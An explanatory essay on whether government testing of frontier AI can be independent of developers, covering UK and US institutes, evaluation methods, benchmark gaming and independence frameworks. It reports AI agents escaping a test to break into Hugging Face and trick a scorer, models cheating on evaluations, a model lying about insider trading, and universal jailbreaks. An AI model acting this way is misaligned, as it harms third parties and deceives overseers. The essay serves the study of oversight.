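# Whether Government Testing of Advanced AI Can Be Independent of the Companies Being Tested

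## Who tests advanced AI for governments, and how?

Government bodies test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Only a few companies, called developers, train these models and decide on their release. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Britain founded the first state body to do this testing in November 2023, and other governments followed. Most of the testing depends on access that developers grant voluntarily, often before customers or the public can use the model (pre-release testing).

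Governments test advanced AI through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse them or adding filters that block them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of Zero Energy, a test in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network without human help. It is a good example because it shows most of the usual steps.

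Evaluators begin by choosing a danger. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, calls this stage risk modelling. Analysts trace a path from something a model might be able to do, such as writing a certain kind of code, to a real-world harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They then look for abilities along that path that a test could measure. For Zero Energy, the ability was breaking into a well-protected network.

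In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. But that network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that such environments would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. Zero Energy was the harder replacement. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network had encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, and nobody had planted a weakness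 for the models to find.

UK AISI tries to finish this preparation before a model arrives, because the developer may be about to release it. Its staff write down the methods and scoring rules and draft the report in advance. In 2024 the institute planned to test in three tiers. Quick automated tests would come first, taking one or two weeks including checks. If those raised concern, slower manual work would follow, and if the concern persisted, experts would probe the model for several weeks.

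Testers also need access to the model itself. OpenAI said that UK AISI had worked with a pre-release version, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported, and the models ran with their safeguards switched off. Switching safeguards off is common practice, because testers learn little about whether a model can attack a network if it refuses to try.

Testers then try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They reword instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or build software around it (known as scaffolding) that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. Too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Results also depend on how much computing the model may use. Claude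 Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Zero Energy was scored pass or fail, based on whether a model obtained the credential that proves administrative control of the research network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber reported much lower figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50, which must describe one fast run. Partial credit is more informative when a task has stages. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. For written answers, in biology for example, experts draw up a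 marking scheme, another AI model applies it, and the testers check its marks against those of human graders.

The last step is the report. The findings on Zero Energy went to the Prime Minister before UK AISI published them, along with a long list of caveats. The network had no human security team, no cloud services and no real users. The testers had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many evaluations never reach the public in this form. UK AISI publishes only a selection of its results, and in June 2026 the US administration reportedly told its own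 testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

### Kinds of test and kinds of tester

Zero Energy is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when nothing holds it back. Simpler capability tests consist of questions. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a set of 101 microbiology questions on which the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Human uplift studies, which are more elaborate, compare people who have a model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. They come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, which is whether the model makes a would-be attacker more dangerous, but they are slow and hard to design.

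A safeguard test leaves a model's protections on and measures how much effort it takes to get past them. When UK AISI and the company Faculty AI ran such a test in 2023, basic changes of wording defeated a model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. Defences have improved since, but in February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's safeguards across many different requests.

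Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has requested anything harmful. In an early demonstration for UK AISI, the research group Apollo Research put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal and then had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. Because the demonstration used only one scenario, it could not show how often such conduct would occur in ordinary use. By September 2026, UK AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

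A model's behaviour can also make a capability test less reliable. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a shortcut. Later that year it disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Governments therefore take on some risk when they test dangerous models.

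Three kinds of tester can run any of these tests. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own system. In second-party testing, the developer pays a contractor to do it. (In older industries the "second party" is usually the customer, but writers on AI tend to use the term for contractors.) A third-party evaluator belongs to neither the developer nor its customers, and may be a public body, a charity or a private firm.

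It can be hard to tell from outside whether a tester is a contractor or a third party. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, reports a 39% success rate for the model on one set of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such work is second-party or third-party depending on who commissioned it and who paid for it, which can't be determined from the scores. UK AISI argues that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. That is plausible for a public body, but the label "third-party" establishes only whom the tester works for, not what the tester got to see or who had a say over the findings.

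### The public bodies

The British government launched UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023; it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has described itself from the start as an independent evaluator and a "secondary check", but not a regulator. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. In November 2024 its director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give the institute a statutory basis, which they called critical to "giving us the power and independence required" for the job. Two years later it still had none. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a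 model and relies on goodwill, which proved fragile in autumn 2026, when a White House request to developers interrupted its access for 17 days. The institute has not asked for a regulator's role. In October 2026 it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, created as a result of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement science agency. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI; NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. On 3 June 2025 (Carvao 2025),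 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence", an order covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

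In 2025 the centre's role changed along with its name. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It is also to guard against what the department considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The same office therefore tests American companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad.

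On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. All five major American developers now took part, but they did so voluntarily. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it. In August the White House completed a voluntary testing framework but did not disclose the document, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary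 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The centre's leadership has also been unsettled. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, one director left after four days, and by October there was a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. The European Commission created it in 2024 as part of its own administration to supervise general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act allows the office to demand information from developers and to evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, so its access does not legally depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

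Many of the national bodies work together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in November 2024, as a network of about ten AI safety institutes. It met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on common evaluation practices.

### What a test result can support

Success in a capability test supports the fairly firm but narrow claim that the model can do at least that much under the test's conditions. UK AISI concluded from a test called The Last Ones that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Saying more about well-defended systems required a new test with different models.

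Failures are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the testers did not put enough time, money or ingenuity into drawing that ability out. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are more reliable, provided that testers put similar effort into each model.

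To certify a model as safe, a tester would have to rely on this weaker kind of evidence and conclude from a limited number of failed attempts that nobody will succeed later with better tools. UK AISI has consistently refused to certify models as safe. In February 2024 it stated that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that October, in *Early lessons*, it judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. Ilott and Leung repeated a month later that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'" The October 2024 judgement was still on the institute's website in July 2026, and nothing in the institute's later work contradicts it. Certification also requires a standard, and in October 2026 UK AISI was still describing best practice that might "later inform formal technical standards".

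At present, testing can warn people about risks. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Developers can also use the findings to fix weak safeguards before release. They still decide whether to release, and UK AISI disclaims responsibility for that decision.

A government can give such warnings without anyone's permission when a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained model for anyone to download. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in this way, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But UK AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so the newest dangers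 are likely to appear first in models that developers keep on their own computers. Government testers depend on the companies for access to these closed models and for much of the knowledge needed to test them well. UK AISI has written that proper testing requires a version without safeguards, the means to train the model further, the results of the developer's internal tests and regular conversations with the staff who know the model best.

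## Is it a problem if companies test their own models?

Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities before release, and they know those models better than any outsider. The usual argument against leaving the testing to them is that companies should not mark their own homework. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Prime Minister, used the phrase in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a few days before his government launched what is now UK AISI. He said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations building it, and that competition gave them reasons to build quickly.

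The phrase "grading their own homework" returned in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of these failures largely because the companies had chosen to report them. Earlier that year, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a longer case for outside checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*, citing the poor record of self-assessment in other industries.

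Most people who make this argument stand to gain if it succeeds. Sunak was announcing a new government body when he made it. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to check developers. His article with Hadfield backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and from UL Solutions, which certifies products. Compulsory outside checks would bring such organisations work and influence. Developers have a larger interest on the other side, so motives don't settle the matter, and it is better to examine the argument itself.

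### The argument, step by step

Companies that test their own models have a commercial interest in releasing them, because a new model brings in customers and a delay gives rivals time to catch up. If tests find that a model could help someone build a weapon, the company has to add safeguards or even shelve the product. That incentive can affect the results even if nobody lies. A testing team two weeks from launch may stop looking once the results are reassuring, but recheck them carefully when they are alarming.

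Developers also know far more about their models than anyone outside does. They have the training data, the earlier versions, the internal test results and the staff who have worked with the model for months. Because the company being tested has most of the expertise, a competent outside examiner is hard to find. This makes the comparison with homework slightly misleading, since a teacher normally knows the subject better than the pupil does.

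This advantage matters more because a company that tests its own models also chooses which dangers to look for, how much effort to put into elicitation, what score counts as worrying and how much to publish. Hiring an outside assessor does not necessarily take these choices away from the company. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers share non-public information with assessors, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

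Finally, outsiders cannot repeat the tests. They can use the released product, but with its safeguards on and without the company's internal results. Public information rarely shows a test's exact conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" policy.

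This last step mostly holds for closed models but fails for open-weight ones. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) gives the example of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm Enkrypt AI tested R1 without DeepSeek's help and found it more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and dangerous chemical and biological content.

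If all four claims are true, a clean report from a developer is weak evidence that its model is safe. The report may be accurate and the model harmless, but a reader has little way to tell.

### How much is a clean report worth?

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence could be. Suppose developers are about to release 100 models, 20 of which are hazardous. Without any test, a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being hazardous.

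Now suppose that every developer runs a test that catches 80% of hazardous models and never flags a harmless one, and that every developer publishes the result. The test catches 16 of the 20 hazardous models. The other 4 receive clean reports, as do the 80 harmless models, so 4 of the 84 models with clean reports are hazardous. A clean report therefore lowers the probability that a model is hazardous from 20% to 4.8%.

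If developers disclose only half of the hazardous models they find and report the rest as clean, 8 more hazardous models join the clean group, making 12 out of 92. If weak elicitation also cuts the test's detection rate from 80% to 40%, developers find only 8 hazardous models and disclose 4 of them. The other 16 are among the 96 models reported as clean.

| Testing and reporting | Hazards found | Hazardous models reported clean | All clean reports | Hazardous share of clean reports |
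|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, every result published | 16 | 4 | 84 | 4.8% |
| Good test, half the hazards found reported as clean | 16 | 12 | 92 | 13.0% |
| Weak elicitation, half the hazards found reported as clean | 8 | 16 | 96 | 16.7% |

In the bottom row, the clean report lowers the reader's estimate only from 20% to 16.7%, which hardly justifies running the test.

The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of models that are hazardous, *d* the share of hazardous models that the test detects, and *r* the share of detected hazards that the developer reports truthfully. With no false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean report is hazardous is

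*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

Detection and candour matter only through their product, *dr*, so halving either does the same damage. A developer that publishes everything but elicits so weakly that it catches only 40% of hazards leaves its readers at the same 13% as one that catches 80% and hides half of what it finds. Weak elicitation is harder to prove afterwards than concealment, and it is easier to fall into because it requires no deception and may result from a lack of time.

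Doubt about whether companies publish everything they find also hurts honest developers. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a hazard at 20% before testing and believes the test catches 80% of hazards. If the reader thinks the company is equally likely to publish everything or to hide half of what it finds, a clean report leaves a 9.1% chance of a hazard. That is almost double the 4.8% that would remain if the reader knew the company published everything. A company with nothing to hide would therefore benefit from a credible outside check.

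A company's report of a hazard in its own model deserves more trust than its report that the model is safe. In the example, the test never raises false alarms, so a report of a hazard is conclusive no matter who issues it. Real tests do raise false alarms, but a company has little reason to invent a finding that would hurt its sales.

All of this depends on numbers that nobody has for real models. In particular, there is no evidence that any developer reports half of its hazards as clean. The public record does contain a few cases in which companies were involved in tests of their own products.

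### Two benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built one called FrontierMath from difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Models such as GPT-4 scored below 2% on it. When OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, the company claimed a score of slightly over 25% (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the questions and the solutions. However, OpenAI would receive only the questions for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising at the time. Epoch could publish results for any model, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

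Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until one of its contractors complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. According to the contractor's post, as reported by the news site The Decoder, the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements about the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and blamed a contract that barred disclosure. In a fuller statement, Epoch conceded that it could still have told contributors an AI company was paying, without naming OpenAI.

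Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong, but the arrangement made the score harder for readers to judge. People had treated FrontierMath as an outside test, when OpenAI, which had the most impressive result, owned the questions and had a say over when the public learned that it did.

Meta went further in April 2025, when it entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version to please human voters, and it gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. It came second. The standard version, which the public could download, later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in rank exaggerates the gap in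 quality, since many models on the list had similar scores.

Meta had acknowledged using an experimental version, but LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model. After outside testers noticed that the public model behaved differently, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that others could examine them. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as recounted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on poor terms and said he had had little to do with the company's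 language models for some time, but on this point his account fits what outsiders had already found.

Choosing which result to publish can also distort a score, even without special tuning. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million comparisons on the same leaderboard and found that it let a few large companies test many versions privately and reveal only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their measured scores had differed only by random, normally distributed error, the highest score would still have been about two standard deviations above that version's true level. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality too, so luck would account for only part of any gain. Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta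 and had entered its own models. They disclosed this, and they mainly recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions.

Neither case involved a safety test, in which a company would want a low score for a skill such as weapon-making. But a developer could use the same methods to lower a score. It could test a version of the model that differs from the one it releases, or run a hazard test in several ways and publish the least alarming result. The leaderboard episode came to light because outsiders could compare the entry with a model that Meta had released to everyone. Few people could make that comparison for a biological weapons test on a closed model with its safeguards removed.

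*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower benchmark scores than developers report, partly because developers use non-standard prompts. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND report, and human researchers checked it.) The gap in scores suggests that companies present their models favourably, but also that they are good at getting high performance out of them, which a hazard test requires.

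### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 relate more directly to safety testing. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Many copies of the models worked as agents, acting on their own with software tools. They got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July.

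Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. One of its internal tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, which it announced publicly on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives this chronology, which comes from OpenAI's own investigation. For about a week, the company running the test did not know what its models had done. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the company with detecting the unexpected behaviour, but it did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

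OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. About a month before an alert on 27 June, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The June alert led staff to the same message board, and those on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public knows these embarrassing facts because OpenAI published them in August.

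The company also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. From that material, the groups concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. This corrected the common account that the agents were trying to steal the answers, which they already had a way to produce. METR called the access an excellent precedent. But Forlini notes that OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed warnings of May and June.

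Anthropic's incidents became public differently, because the company discovered and disclosed them itself. According to Freedman and Hadfield, it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into the systems of three other firms some months before, because a contractor had mistakenly left a test environment online. The models took data from one firm and installed malware at another, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

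Freedman and Hadfield conclude that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is only half right for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion and published it without anyone's permission, though the public might not have learned who was responsible. The claim fits Anthropic better. Anthropic's disclosure is also stronger evidence of candour, because the company was under less outside pressure to look for incidents, although OpenAI's admission had just made such searches hard to avoid.

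These cases can't be used to estimate how often companies disclose such incidents, because any that a company successfully concealed would not be among them. They are more informative about detection. In early July, OpenAI could have honestly reported that its test was running normally and been wrong. In the terms of the calculation above, *d* was low whatever the value of *r*. Removing the commercial motive would not have fixed the problem, and UK AISI, which has no commercial motive, later had a similar incident. The break-ins support having more people look, with enough access to see what is happening, but they are weaker evidence that developers conceal what they find.

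### What developers can say in reply

The best reply to the conflict of interest is that developers are better at testing. They have full access and most of the specialists, and an outsider with neither will miss hazards that they would catch. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that an independent tester publishes everything but, with poorer access, detects only 50% of hazardous models. A model it reports as clean still has an 11.1% chance of being hazardous. The chance is 13% if a developer detects 80% of hazardous models and hides half of those it finds, but only 4.8% if it hides none. At these detection rates, replacing the developer with the outsider helps only if the developer reports fewer than 62.5% of the hazardous models it finds.

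So independence can do more harm than good if it comes with poor access. But both testers can be used. If the developer that hides half and the weaker outsider both examine every model, and their misses are unrelated, only 7% of the models that both report as clean are hazardous. In practice they would tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the benefit would be smaller. The reply is therefore a good reason for developers to keep testing and for outsiders to have proper access, but not for relying on developers alone.

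Developers can also argue, with some justification, that liability and reputation restrain them. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Meta's Llama 4 results and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organisation. Brookings adds that customers avoid products they cannot trust, although it presents this as a reason for outside review before release.

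But companies face these penalties only if they are exposed, and the homework argument is about cases where exposure is unlikely. The penalties also work poorly for the worst harms. It may be impossible to trace a biological attack to the model that helped the attacker, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Liability can even discourage careful testing, because a written finding that a model is dangerous could help anyone who later sues.

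The third reply is that companies do act on bad results. In late September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The decision was costly, and no regulator had ordered it. It is strong evidence against the cynical view that developers will release whatever they have built, and the calculation above gives reason to believe this sort of admission.

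The case is less useful for judging how far to trust clean reports. OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, while state investigations were open and another accident would have been unusually damaging. A company in a calmer year, with a competitor about to launch, might read a borderline result differently. One well-publicised refusal also does not show how many other doubtful results a company judged acceptable, since those models went on sale with reassuring reports. The case proves that self-testing can stop a release, but nobody outside the companies knows how reliably it does so.

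### Does the argument call for a government tester?

The homework argument alone supports testing by someone who gains nothing from release, can see enough to do the job and can publish what they find, but that tester need not be a government. Freedman and Hadfield draw comparisons with both public regulators, who decide whether aircraft may fly and medicines may be sold, and private auditors, who examine company accounts. They want licensed private bodies for AI. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed.

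The case for a government tester needs further premises, and Sunak gave two. He said that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that only states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. The first is more persuasive. A tester may need secret knowledge of how nuclear or biological weapons work to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one, and a government will not readily share that knowledge with a private auditor. The same is true of intelligence about what hostile states and criminal groups can already do. This reasoning covers a limited set of dangers. It gives much less reason for a government to test whether a chatbot provides reliable medical information, which a competent private laboratory could do just as well.

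Legitimacy and power are harder to assess. Brookings argues that only a government agency has the authority to bring the relevant parties together and produce an agreed way to measure risk. It cites NIST as a precedent, which has ranked facial recognition systems by accuracy since 2017 using software that developers submit voluntarily. This shows that a public body can become a respected tester without compelling companies to take part. But developers may be less willing to volunteer models for weapons tests, where the best result they can hope for is no bad news, than facial recognition companies are to seek a good ranking they can show to customers.

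Private testers have a similar conflict of interest if the company being tested chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A publicly funded government laboratory avoids this financial dependence but may have a different conflict of interest, because governments want their own countries' AI companies to succeed. The American testing centre has formal instructions to defend American AI companies' interests abroad.

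Public ownership also doesn't answer most of the homework argument if the company still controls the testing. An outside author wrote FrontierMath, but OpenAI owned the questions. OpenAI also set the dates of METR and Redwood's inquiry, although both were outsiders. A government laboratory would be in much the same position if it tested only the version a developer supplied, for as long as the developer allowed, and published only what the developer approved, even though it had no stake in the model's sale.

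## What would make a government tester independent?

A government tester's independence depends on who can make or block particular decisions, and a tester can be independent in some respects but not others.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and results, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources they need. It also requires that evaluators can run and repeat the tests, and can keep doing so over time. Undue influence is hard to observe, since outsiders rarely know why a tester softened a sentence. Under a definition that people could check, a government tester is independent of a developer if the developer cannot change what the tester examines, concludes or publishes by refusing, withdrawing or offering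 something. Contracts, budgets and publication records can show whether a developer has this power, even if it has never used it.

### AEF-1, a standard for a single evaluation

The closest thing to an agreed standard is AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems or study how to test them. Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist dated 4 December 2025. The forum's other founding members included METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the EU AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

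Under AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any questions it likes, and should ideally have access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to experiment, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

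SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the AEF-1 standard, has published its rules for applying it. It asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio may remove. They cannot have a result removed because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any deletion materially affects its conclusions.

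In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum applied similar principles to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that developers neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those developers, and that keep full editorial control. The forum also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ.

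AEF-1's rules apply to the people who wrote them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the rules are not strict enough because they overlook recent employment at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company to found an evaluation group with money from a charity whose donor also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company's model, his sister, who still works there, offers him a job at four times his salary.

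A government can close some of these gaps more easily than a small charity can, by forbidding its staff to own shares or restricting the jobs they take after they leave. But Bak-Coleman also objects that a tester hoping to examine a company's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, and this objection applies fully to public bodies. AEF-1 cannot remove that reason because it sets conditions for only one evaluation at a time.

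### PAAI, a framework for the whole arrangement

Adan and colleagues designed the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) to assess whether an evaluator's circumstances allow it to meet, and keep meeting, conditions like these. Its most useful idea is to divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what counts as a harm, which tasks and measures to use, how to score the answers and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs. An evaluator can have both, only one or neither, so there are four possible arrangements.

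| | Controls or operates the infrastructure | Relies on others' infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Leads the design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Works to others' design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The researchers first applied the framework to African evaluation projects from between November 2022 and December 2025. They assessed 47 sources in detail and kept 12 projects. Three people separately coded each project using public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

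One of the projects was Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it, but the team could reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through the companies' online services. The team used free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rated the team's independence as partial because the team published freely but would have had to stop if the companies had ended its access.

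Teams that led the design but did not control the infrastructure rated partial at best. Only two projects rated high, and neither needed extensive resources. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a charitable grant. SAfriSenti, a South African project that labelled the sentiment of tweets, used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

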